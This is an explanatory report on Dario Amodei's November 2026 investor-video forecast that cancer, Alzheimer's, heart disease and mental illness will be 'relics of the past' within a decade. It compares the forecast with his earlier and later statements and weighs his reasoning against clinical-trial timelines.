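# Dario Amodei's November 2026 prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" within a decade

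## What did Dario Amodei say, and where did he say it?

On 10 November 2026, the artificial intelligence company Anthropic published a video for people considering buying its shares. In it, chief executive Dario Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", which means by November 2036. Heart disease and cancer kill more people worldwide than any other groups of disease, and Alzheimer's, the most common cause of dementia, has no cure.

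Amodei added that "if we do this right" people could create "an age of miracles" and solve problems "that have eluded us for millennia", as quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). He also tied the medical promise to his company's reputation for caution. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "which gets the risks right" would also be the one with "the license to operate". In business, this term means the public's informal consent for a company or an industry to carry on, which the public can withdraw. Amodei seems to mean that society will let AI companies work on the great diseases only if it trusts them, and that it will trust the ones that handle the dangers well.

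In the same week, at an event hosted by JPMorgan Chase, Amodei told the bank's chief, Jamie Dimon, "We're very paranoid" about AI safety, according to AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026). JPMorgan was one of the banks leading the share sale. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, a blog post from the day the video came out, called the second half of Amodei's pitch the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach that he had seen. But he doubted that trust would work that way, because enough gloom might leave users trusting no AI company at all.

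Amodei's condition, "If we do this right", is in his sentence about miracles. His sentence about the four diseases has no condition, and its only hedge, "I think", is next to the deadline. He sounded unsure about when the diseases would disappear, but not about whether they would. A generous listener may apply the condition to the forecast too, since the two remarks plainly belong to one line of thought, and then a bad outcome with AI would excuse a missed forecast. In the remarks the press quoted, Amodei did not say what doing it right would mean.

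### The speaker and his company

Amodei was a scientist before he ran a company. He earned his doctorate at Princeton in biophysics, which uses the methods of physics to study living things, and worked there on the electrical activity of networks of nerve cells. He then did research at Stanford's medical school before moving into AI, where he became vice president of research at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. So he knows firsthand how slow a biological experiment can be, unlike most technology executives who talk about disease. But he is not a physician, and he has not taken a drug through human trials.

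Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, after disagreements with its leaders over how to build AI. They launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026). The company makes Claude, a family of AI models that businesses and individuals pay to use for tasks such as writing, programming and research. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025.

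Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei is chief executive and sits on the board, and his sister is president and chairs it. Under the plan in the filing, the seven co-founders together would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, though a separate trust would choose a majority of the directors. Amodei had a great deal of say over how the company used its money and computers when he made the forecast.

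### The share sale and the video

Until November 2026, Anthropic's founders, employees and private investors held its shares, and nobody could buy them on a stock exchange. Listing the shares on the Nasdaq, an exchange in New York, lets anyone with a brokerage account trade them. The first sale of shares to the public is called an initial public offering, or IPO. Before an IPO, an American company must file a long document with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed its document on 26 October.

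A roadshow is a series of presentations that a company makes to possible investors shortly before it first sells shares to the public. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*, describes these as usually being promotional events for institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers. Anthropic also put a video on its listing website, where anyone could watch it. American law regulates what a company may tell investors at this stage. On the day the roadshow began, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was offering 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each. Deutscher calculates that the sale would raise $64.35 billion at the top of that range. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) set the final price above the range, at $83.

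The video runs for about 42 minutes, and Anthropic divided it into eleven chapters. The first is an introduction, and the next three cover the company's opportunity and advantages, its products, and its research, including safety research. The fifth is titled "Bristol Myers Squibb", after the drug company. The next five cover computing power, the consulting firm Accenture, the strategy for selling to large businesses, the insurer AIG, and the financial model. The last is a conclusion.

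No chapter title mentions disease or biology. The closest is the one on Bristol Myers Squibb. It is the first of three chapters whose titles name outside companies, which suggests it is an example of a big business using Claude. The company is relevant to Amodei's prediction because it sells medicines for cancer, heart disease and schizophrenia, which fall under three of the four illnesses he named. But if a drug company finds Claude useful, that is evidence about software sales and only very indirect evidence about whether cancer will be gone by 2036.

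Many people saw the forecast without this context. A short clip was already circulating on 10 November. In Reece's transcript of it, Amodei goes straight from "less than a decade" to the company that gets the risks right, without the "age of miracles" remark or its "if". Someone who saw only the clip heard an unconditional promise about four diseases, followed immediately by a reason to prefer Anthropic. Neither Reece nor TechSpot gave the minute or chapter the words came from.

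### The founders' letter

Investors also had a much more careful statement on the subject, in a letter from the seven co-founders, including Amodei, that went out with the October filing, two weeks before the video. Turner (2026) reprinted the letter's main passages on biology the next day in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. The founders expected AI to speed up progress in biology and medicine "profoundly", "potentially curing" a number of ancient diseases. They also wrote that AI, "if managed well", could "bring cures for major diseases within reach".

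| | Amodei in the video | The founders in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases, the major infectious diseases |
| What happens to them | They "will be relics of the past" | AI is "potentially curing" them; cures come "within reach" |
| By when | "less than a decade" | No date in these passages |
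| Condition | "if we do this right", in a separate sentence | "if managed well" |

The lists overlap on three diseases. Mental illness appears only in the video. It is arguably the hardest to imagine as a relic, since it ranges from a phobia of spiders to schizophrenia, and doctors diagnose it from what patients say and do, with no blood test or scan to confirm it. The letter instead lists rare genetic diseases and infections, which are easier targets. Many rare genetic diseases come from a fault in a single gene, which gives researchers a definite thing to repair, and medicine has already wiped out one major infection, smallpox. Both lists are only examples, since Amodei said "things like" before he named his four, and the founders wrote "including".

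The wording of these claims matters more than which diseases they list. A cure "within reach" is one that nobody has yet, and "potentially curing" means only that a cure is possible, with no date given. If, in 2036, a promising Alzheimer's treatment were halfway through its trials and every other disease on the list were much as it is today, the founders could fairly say they had been right. It is hard to think of any outcome by 2036 that would prove the letter wrong, except AI having done nothing for medicine.

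"Relics of the past" is a different sort of claim because it is about the diseases rather than the treatments. A relic is something left over from an earlier time, so on the strictest reading the four illnesses would have to be nearly gone from the population, as smallpox is. That would require not only discovering a treatment but getting it to almost everyone who needs it, in poor countries as well as rich ones. On a looser reading, a reliable cure would exist and patients in countries with good health care could get it, so the disease would survive mainly where people can't get that care. People call scurvy a thing of the past in this sense, though doctors still see cases. On an even looser reading, science would have solved the problem in principle, with the trials and factories still to come. This reading makes the forecast much easier to meet and is close to what the founders wrote in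 the letter, but it stretches the word "relic" a long way.

If the video forecast comes true on either of the first two readings, the letter's forecast also comes true for the diseases they share, but the reverse does not hold. Anyone who defends the video forecast by pointing to the letter is therefore defending a weaker claim. The same applies to pointing to Amodei's September 2026 version, in which he gave AI five to ten years to help cure most diseases, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. Headline writers changed "relics" to "cure" and "eliminate", which are different claims from the original and from each other.

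The letter is more specific than the video about the risks that a company has to "get right". The passages that Turner reprinted mention cyberattacks, biological weapons, economic disruption and the use of AI by authoritarian governments to watch and repress their people. The founders conceded there that guarding against such harms is "to some degree in tension" with the ordinary incentives of a for-profit company. They also made some smaller medical claims that can be checked sooner. They said Claude has already helped discover a molecular machine that might one day be used to edit genes. They also said, in a passage Constantin quoted, that Anthropic's work with drug companies can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". That may well save time on the report, but the trial itself takes as long as before.

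### Medical terms

Arguments about the forecast often go wrong because the two sides are measuring different things. A handful of standard terms keeps them apart.

A cure permanently eliminates a disease. A treatment that controls a disease slows or suppresses it, and the patient usually has to stay on the treatment. Two to three months of tablets cure hepatitis C in nearly every patient. HIV drugs suppress the virus, but it comes back when the patient stops taking them. Most treatment of heart disease is also control. A stent, for example, props open a narrowed artery but leaves the disease in the artery wall. The distinction is harder to make with cancer, because it takes years to tell a cure from a long remission.

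**Incidence** is the number of new cases of a disease in a population in a year. Prevention lowers it, but a cure generally doesn't unless the disease is infectious. For example, if a pill cured every case of bowel cancer, just as many people would still develop it.

**Prevalence** is the number of people living with a disease at a given time. It depends on how many people fall ill and how long they stay ill. If 1,000 people a year develop a disease and live with it for five years on average, about 5,000 have it at any moment. A drug that doubles the time they live with the disease, without curing them, raises that to about 10,000. Prevalence can therefore rise because treatment has improved, which makes it a misleading measure for judging a forecast like this one.

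**Age-standardised mortality** is the death rate from a disease, adjusted so that older and younger populations can be compared. Statisticians calculate the death rate in each age group, then apply those rates to a fixed standard population. Suppose a disease kills 1 in 1,000 people under 65 each year and 20 in 1,000 of those over 65. If a tenth of a country's people are over 65, the unadjusted death rate is 2.9 per 1,000. If that share grows to a fifth, the unadjusted rate rises to 4.8, but the age-standardised rate stays the same because the death rate in each age group hasn't changed. The adjustment makes a large difference for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's because they kill mainly older people and most countries' populations are getting older.

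**Phase 1 trials** are the first tests of a treatment in people. Researchers give it to a small group, typically 20 to 100, to see whether it is safe and what dose people can tolerate. The volunteers are often healthy, though researchers usually test cancer drugs in cancer patients.

In **Phase 2 trials**, researchers study a treatment in up to several hundred people who have the disease. They look for the first signs that it works, choose the dose and identify the more common side effects. Many treatments that looked good in the laboratory fail at this stage.

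Phase 3 trials test whether a treatment benefits patients in large groups, from several hundred people to many thousands. Researchers randomly assign patients to the new treatment or to a comparison, which may be the best existing treatment or a placebo, and compare the outcomes. Regulators usually want these results before approving a drug for sale, but they make exceptions for some serious or rare diseases.

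## How had he put the forecast before, and has he changed it since?

Amodei had been making similar predictions for two years before the video. In October 2024 he wrote that AI could defeat most serious diseases within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI", his term for AI that is more capable than leading experts in most fields, can work on its own and runs in very many copies. He also set a separate goal for each disease. In November 2026 he counted from the day he spoke and used one phrase for all four diseases. After Anthropic's shares began trading, he returned to more careful wording but did not withdraw the forecast.

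In the table, the words in quotation marks are Amodei's own and the rest is paraphrase.

| Date and place | Diseases | What would happen | How sure he sounded | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness and others | A separate goal for each | "my guess", "probably", "seem possible" | When powerful AI arrives |
| November 2025, CBS interview | Most cancers, Alzheimer's | Treatments for cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's | Could happen | When AI can work with top scientists |
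| 15 August 2026, post on X | Cancer | "actually curing cancer" | No forecast | No clock |
| Late August 2026, report of a post | Most human diseases | AI helps to cure them | Could happen | At once |
| 23 September 2026, comment on a repost | Most diseases | A cure | Possible, though it sounds hard | At once, if AI is used at every stage of research |
| 10 November 2026, video | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | "relics of the past" | "will", "I think" | At once |
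| After the 19 November listing | None named | A century of medical progress in a decade | Could happen | When AI is powerful enough |

### The goals in the 2024 essay

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described what powerful AI might bring "if everything goes right", a condition close to the one he attached to his "age of miracles" in the video. He first defined powerful AI to set a clear threshold "at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks and direct laboratory experiments through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

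He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and for the essay he assumed it would come reasonably soon. The five to ten years were therefore his estimate of how long medicine would need once the AI existed. He guessed that biologists could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in that time, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He listed what that progress might include, but warned that he had no "rigorous methodology" and that the list would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

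His goal for **cancer** was the easiest to measure. He foresaw the "elimination of most cancer" and said cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases seemed possible. About 20 million people now develop cancer each year, so a 95% cut would leave about a million. He wrote that cancer was probably the hardest disease on his list to destroy completely, and that he would not be surprised if some rare, difficult cancers persisted.

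Amodei's 2024 goal for **Alzheimer's** was prevention. He saw a good chance that fairly simple measures would eventually prevent the disease once scientists understood its cause, but he thought that damage in people who already had it "may be very difficult to reverse". People often live with Alzheimer's for years, so even if a perfect preventive drug reached everyone in 2034, many people who had fallen ill earlier would still have the disease in 2036. Researchers could therefore fully meet his 2024 goal without making Alzheimer's a relic of the past by 2036.

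Amodei gave **heart disease** very little space. He put it in a catch-all group with diabetes, obesity and autoimmune diseases, under the heading "Improved treatment of most other ailments". He gave no percentage and did not mention a cure. He may have thought the problem was already well on the way to being solved, since he noted that deaths from heart disease had fallen by more than half and that most diseases in the group seemed easier than cancer or Alzheimer's. Between 2024 and 2026, his promise grew more for heart disease than for the other three diseases in the video.

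The promise for **mental illness** changed less. Amodei wrote that "most mental illness can probably be cured", giving post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, schizophrenia and addiction as examples, though he said he was not an expert in psychiatric disease. He expected conditions that might come from brain structure, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, to be harder. In his closing summary, he wrote more cautiously that AI would probably "vastly improve treatments for, or even cure" most mental illness.

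The 2024 essay also contained the idea behind "relics of the past". Amodei hoped that when his friends' children grew up, any mention of disease would sound to them "the way scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague sounds to us". He left open whether even infectious diseases would disappear worldwide, because that would depend on poverty and inequality as well as science.

### From the essay to the summer of 2026

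In November 2025, Amodei repeated the idea to a much larger audience on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the interview in *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026). Amodei said that if AI could work with top scientists, medicine might advance ten times as fast and fit a century of progress into five to ten years. He said AI might help find treatments for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and even double the human lifespan. This was a shorter version of the essay's forecast, and the timeline still depended on AI reaching a certain level.

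Amodei gave a clearer idea of when powerful AI might arrive in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI. He wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, but also "considerably further out". The next month, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI models could be a country of geniuses "in one to two years". On that estimate, the forecast period would start between early 2027 and early 2028.

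Amodei may have grouped the four illnesses together before the video. Strangelove-AI (2026), an unsigned web summary from February, says he thinks an AI biologist could eliminate cancer, Alzheimer's and cardiovascular disease within five to ten years, and it extends the idea to depression and bipolar disorder. This is weak evidence, because the summary's only direct quotes from him on disease are the much milder claims that AI will "help us cure cancer" and "may help us to eradicate tropical diseases".

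### The August admission

On 15 August 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Constantin (2026) quotes the post in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. Amodei added that the claim that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that "most people think it is deceptive". He said the thing that would work was "actually curing cancer".

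In the posts, Amodei was answering critics who blamed him for the public's growing hostility to AI. According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), which called the posts rare social media remarks, the critics objected to his warnings that AI could destroy jobs and concentrate power. Amodei denied that his message had been disproportionately negative and pointed to the 2024 essay. He thought people distrusted AI companies mainly because they had distrusted corporations for decades. He also endorsed a central AI regulator like FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

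An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies deliver advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on their prices, lobbying and secrecy, and on who ended up with the power. It's a good objection, because it means even a cure for cancer might not win the trust Amodei expected from it.

Amodei's point in August was that repeating the forecast no longer persuaded anyone. He did not say that it was wrong, or that he himself found it deceptive. He had worried about this in 2024 too, when he wrote that AI companies talking about the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists". Twelve weeks after the August post, with cancer still uncured, he made the claim again in a video, in stronger terms than before. By the standard he had set in August, it should not have persuaded anyone. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) set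 the August and video statements side by side in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*.

### How the clock moved

The first sign of a change came within two weeks of the August post. On 28 August, The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported on a new post by Amodei. The article doesn't quote him, but in its paraphrase he thought AI might help to cure most illnesses "within the next five to ten years". If the paraphrase is accurate, he was now counting those years from the present.

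He was counting from the present again on 23 September, when he reposted the news that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面新闻) covered his comment in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). Amodei said that curing most diseases in the next five to ten years sounded hard, but could still happen if researchers used AI at every stage of biomedical research and development. He expected AI to help find new drug targets and treatments and to speed up the experiments that test them. His forecast now depended on how widely researchers used AI, whereas in 2024 it had depended on how good AI became.

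In the video he left out both conditions. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the period in his 2024 forecast had depended on the arrival of powerful AI rather than on a calendar year. It also reworded the new claim to say that the four diseases would no longer be major unsolved challenges for medicine, which is much milder than calling them relics.

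The forecast's end date depends on when powerful AI arrives, except in the two versions that count from the present.

| Version | Powerful AI in 2026 | Powerful AI in 2027 | Powerful AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 essay | 2031–2036 | 2032–2037 | 2035–2040 |
| September 2026 comment | 2031–2036 | 2031–2036 | 2031–2036 |
| November 2026 video | Before November 2036 | Before November 2036 | Before November 2036 |

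Amodei has not really brought the deadline forward. In the 2024 essay he imagined achieving everything on his list "7-12 years from now", or between October 2031 and October 2036, and said this would fit "an aggressive AI timeline". The deadline in the video is almost the same as the end of that range. In 2024 he presented this outcome as the result of unusually fast progress in AI, but he presented it to investors as simply what he thought would happen.

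The essay's and the video's timelines differ widely if powerful AI arrives late. If it came in 2030, medicine would have ten years, until 2040, under the essay's forecast but only about six under the video's, which is close to the fastest pace Amodei had ever proposed. Even his early 2026 estimate leaves little room. If powerful AI came in early 2028 and medicine then needed the full ten years, the diseases would last until 2038, about two years past the video's deadline.

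It is quite plausible that by November 2026 Amodei believed powerful AI had arrived or was about to, so the period in his earlier forecast had already begun. That would explain why the dates agree so well, but he did not say so in the remarks that the press quoted. It also would not explain why he went from predicting better treatment of heart disease and prevention of Alzheimer's to predicting that both would disappear.

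### After the listing

Amodei returned to the subject on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, in a speech at the Nasdaq about his father, Riccardo. Singh reports in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that the chance of curing the disease that killed Riccardo rose to about 95% a few years after his death. In an earlier interview Amodei had put the gap at three or four years. The story is a strong argument for speeding up research, since a few years made the difference between life and death. It also describes a more modest success than the one in the video, because doctors became able to cure nearly everyone with the disease but people could still get it.

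In remarks that Anthropic shared after the listing, he was more careful about how far the work had got. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quotes him as saying, "At this point, all we have are early results". He added that "experiments and clinical trials will still take time", though AI could speed them up substantially. He again spoke of fitting a century of progress into a decade and again made this depend on sufficiently powerful AI working alongside people, which is close to the 2024 version. The remarks usefully clarify the state of the research, but they don't withdraw the date, because someone can believe that the results so far are early and also that the four diseases will be gone by 2036.

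He also promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI systems were safe and would stay under human control. In September he had gone further, telling CBS News, "We need to slow down". The 2024 forecast counted from the arrival of powerful AI, so a slowdown would move its deadline back without making it less credible. The deadline in the video is fixed, so every year that Anthropic or its rivals spend on caution before powerful AI arrives leaves medicine one year less to meet it.

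## Why does he think ten years could be enough?

Amodei set out his argument in the 2024 essay. He thinks that AI could find powerful new research tools at least ten times as fast as people do, that 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress would be enough to defeat most diseases, and that a very effective treatment could get through human trials in about a year. He makes a fairly good case for faster discovery but a much weaker one for one-year trials, and the ten-year deadline depends more on the trials.

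### Returns to intelligence

Amodei began by rejecting two extreme views. One is that very intelligent AI would transform the world within days by improving itself and then solving every other problem. He thought this ignored the time it takes to build hardware and run biological experiments, and wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The other is that scarce data and slow institutions already limit how fast progress happens, so more intelligence would add very little. He noted that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias had raised this as a serious concern. He answered that he could think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster, as long as they could run experiments as well as think.

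Amodei borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output from adding one more unit of it and changing nothing else. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei applied the idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. It helps a lot when good ideas are scarce, but little when people already know what to do and are waiting for something else.

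Amodei named five things that limit what more intelligence can do. One is the speed of the physical world. Human cells divide only about once a day, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay. Following ten generations of cells therefore takes about ten days, however clever the researcher is. Experiments also often have to happen in order, because each depends on the previous result.

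Another limit is scarce data, because a smarter analyst can't recover information that the instruments didn't record. Amodei once worked on measuring large numbers of proteins at once, and he complained that the results did not show which types of cell the proteins came from.

Living things also have so many interacting parts that it is hard to predict what changing one of them will do. McCarty gives the example of a gene called Akt1. When scientists deleted it in mice, about 40% died as newborns, and the rest survived and looked entirely normal.

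Human constraints, such as laws, ethics and habits, also slow research. Researchers could learn faster by giving untested drugs to thousands of people, but this would harm many of them and is illegal.

The last limit is physical law. Amodei's examples, such as the speed of light, came from outside biology, but physical law limits biologists too. Because of the wavelength of light, an ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, and many viruses are smaller than that. Biologists got around this by building microscopes that use electrons.

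Amodei expected AI to find many ways around these limits. For instance, it might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now have to learn from live animals. So he thought the limits would hold AI back a great deal at first, then less and less. A ten-year forecast depends on how quickly that happens.

### The tools behind most progress

Amodei had in mind a "virtual biologist" that would choose experiments, invent new methods, and direct laboratory robots or human assistants as a professor directs graduate students. Many biologists doubted in 2024 that AI would transform their field, because better analysis does not improve poor data. Amodei thought they were mistakenly picturing AI as just a tool for data analysis.

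He then made the claim on which he built his estimate. He thought that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a broad tool or technique, drove more than half of all progress in biology. These are some of his examples:

- CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes in living things.
- Cheap sequencing, which lets them read DNA.
- CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogramme them to attack a target such as a cancer.
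- Optogenetics, which lets researchers make a nerve cell fire by shining light on it.

Thousands of other projects can use a tool like this. Such tools also made him hopeful about Alzheimer's. Scientists do not know exactly what causes it, and he thought better measuring tools were what they needed to find out. But his figures were impressions, and he gave no count of discoveries to support them.

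He had four reasons for thinking that more intelligence would produce more of these tools. A tiny number of researchers make the discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. The discoveries often come years later than they could have. Many start as small, makeshift projects, so money alone doesn't explain them. And most don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on different ones at the same time. He concluded that hundreds more could be made, and that millions of copies of an AI would help make them.

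These reasons are suggestive, but some of them have other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery also gets money, equipment and the best students, all of which help with the next. Amodei's main example of a late discovery was CRISPR. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system it comes from, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Part of that delay was due to a lack of data. Biologists worked out in 2005 that the system stores pieces of viral DNA, which they could do only once databases held enough DNA sequences to find the matches.

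Anthropic has since tried a search of this kind. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude analysed more than 200,000 DNA sequences and helped identify an unknown enzyme system, ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers then confirmed the finding in the laboratory. Amodei reposted this news in September. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) called the work a major advance because the AI had done it mostly on its own, but added that the company's experts did not know what the system does. By October the discovery had become controversial, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026).

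ART is decent evidence that many copies of an AI can search in parallel. But finding the CRISPR system was quick compared with working out its uses, which took decades. Nobody has yet worked out what ART is useful for.

### Slow laboratories

McCarty's reply is the most useful objection to this part of the argument, because he shares Amodei's hopes and mostly agrees with him about what slows biology down. He argues that many of the bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". Nearly every experiment in molecular biology involves copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, which takes up to a week. Biologists also can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium, so they have to test it.

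Robots may help less than one would hope. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his laboratory. After six months his team found that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques thought people would have to stay closely involved until a robot could pick up a dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

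McCarty also gives figures that allow a rough test of Amodei's claim about tools. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, or about 140,000-fold. Sequencing is on Amodei's list of great discoveries, and he thought everything else in medicine "mostly follows" from such discoveries. Cheap sequencing transformed research but did not end any of the four diseases. McCarty attributes this to scientists' ability to read DNA improving much faster than their understanding of it.

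Amodei could fairly reply that sequencing is only one tool, and that AI could work on the bottlenecks McCarty describes. McCarty suggests remedies such as cheaper DNA and faster-growing bacteria. The usual laboratory species, *E. coli*, divides about every 20 minutes, and a species from a Georgia salt marsh divides every 9.4 minutes. But he estimates that making *E. coli* grow twice as fast would save only a day or two per experiment. Making laboratory work ten times as fast would take many improvements of that size.

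McCarty also thought biologists would need faster experiments and better data before they could build really powerful AI for biology, whereas Amodei expected general-purpose AI to arrive first and then improve the experiments. The ART search somewhat supports Amodei's view, since Claude is a general-purpose model.

### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Amodei guessed that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He was very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of expensive new equipment. He thought some number of rounds of trial and error was "irreducible", and that each takes a certain amount of time.

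He was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, an average speed-up of a hundredfold or more. So he thought there was a limit on how soon results could come, but no firm limit on how much AI could discover in total. Suppose a project needs six rounds of experiments, each taking six months and depending on the one before. A thousand teams could finish a thousand such projects in three years, but no team could finish one sooner.

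This weakens the link between the compressed 21st century and any particular disease. Amodei's tenfold figure is for biology as a whole, which can make a century's worth of progress while the chain of experiments needed for an Alzheimer's treatment is still only half finished.

### A century of ordinary progress

Even if AI delivers a century of progress in ten years, the diseases will disappear only if a century would have been enough. Amodei's evidence for cancer was that death rates had been falling by about 2% a year for decades, which he thought put people on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At 2% a year, the rate falls by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% cut, which he thought possible, would take about 148 years. He could answer that new kinds of treatment will beat the trend, and he was excited about drugs that would stop a cancer as it begins, but his forecast would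 then depend on those drugs and get little support from the trend.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had recovered from a cancer that was found early and that doctors could not have treated fifty years before. He expects AI to compress at least fifty years of progress into far less time. Over the last fifty years, doctors learned to treat cancers like his, but cancer as a whole remained one of the world's leading causes of death.

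He had no trend to extend for mental illness. He guessed that science would be on track to cure or prevent most of it within 100 years even without AI, so his prediction needed AI to fit that whole century of progress into a decade. He expected progress from new drugs and genetics, tools that measure and adjust individual nerve cells, better behavioural treatment, and what engineers have learned by building AI. As an example of the last, he mentioned a computational mechanism that researchers found in AI systems and others later found in the brains of mice, which is intriguing but far from a treatment for schizophrenia.

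### Why he thinks trials could be shorter

Amodei accepted that bureaucracy slows trials, but he blamed much of the delay on the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug, he wrote, extends life by a few months and has significant side effects. Researchers need huge studies to measure such a small benefit, and regulators then face a hard decision.

Amodei is right that trials can be smaller when a drug works better. Suppose half of patients survive on the existing treatment. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs roughly 1,600 patients in each group to show that a new drug raises survival to 55%. If the drug raises it to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough. As an example, Amodei cited the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thought two months would have been better. He concluded that a very good treatment could be tested and approved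 in about a year.

But a better drug doesn't always shorten the wait for results. The COVID-19 vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months. Alzheimer's develops over decades. To prove that a drug prevents it, researchers have to wait until people who did not get the drug fall ill, however well the drug works. Amodei admitted in a footnote that ageing poses a very similar problem, since people might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years and not yet know it. He did not apply this to preventing Alzheimer's, though it seems to apply there just as well.

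His best reply is that researchers may not need to wait for the illness itself. They could instead track a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measurement, if they found one that reliably predicts the outcome that matters to patients. He hoped AI would also produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, that predict what a drug will do in people. Fewer drugs would then fail in trials, so researchers would need fewer attempts.

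### A worked example

How much time AI can save depends heavily on the trials. Suppose a new treatment takes 12 years, with 4 years of research followed by 8 years of trials. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the trials, the research takes 0.4 years and the whole project takes 8.4, so the project is only about 1.4 times as fast. The parts of a job that you don't speed up limit how much time you can save, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

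| Research | Testing | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | None |
| 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 times |
| Instant | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 times |
| 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 8.6 times |

If the research had begun on the day Anthropic released the video, a project of 8.4 years would end in April 2035, leaving about 19 months before the deadline to make the treatment and get it to patients. This timeline assumes that the first attempt works. AI could start many attempts at once, which would make it more likely that one succeeds but would not produce the first result any sooner. Treatments already in trials in 2026 are further along, but powerful AI contributed little or nothing to them.

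So faster discovery alone isn't enough to support Amodei's conclusion. If trials took about a year, each attempt would take 1.4 years, and three in a row, which is about what he meant by "a few tries", would take 4.2, well within the decade. Whether his forecast is plausible depends on whether those eight years of testing can shrink to about one.

He also had to assume that new treatments would reach people. He argued that medicine has an unusually good record of this, since doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they are available. That is reasonable, at least for countries that can afford the drugs.

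### What changed in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had already expected AI to improve itself in a footnote to the 2024 essay. He argued there that the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because the other limits would still hold science back. If he was right, faster progress in AI brings forward the start of the five to ten years without shortening them much.

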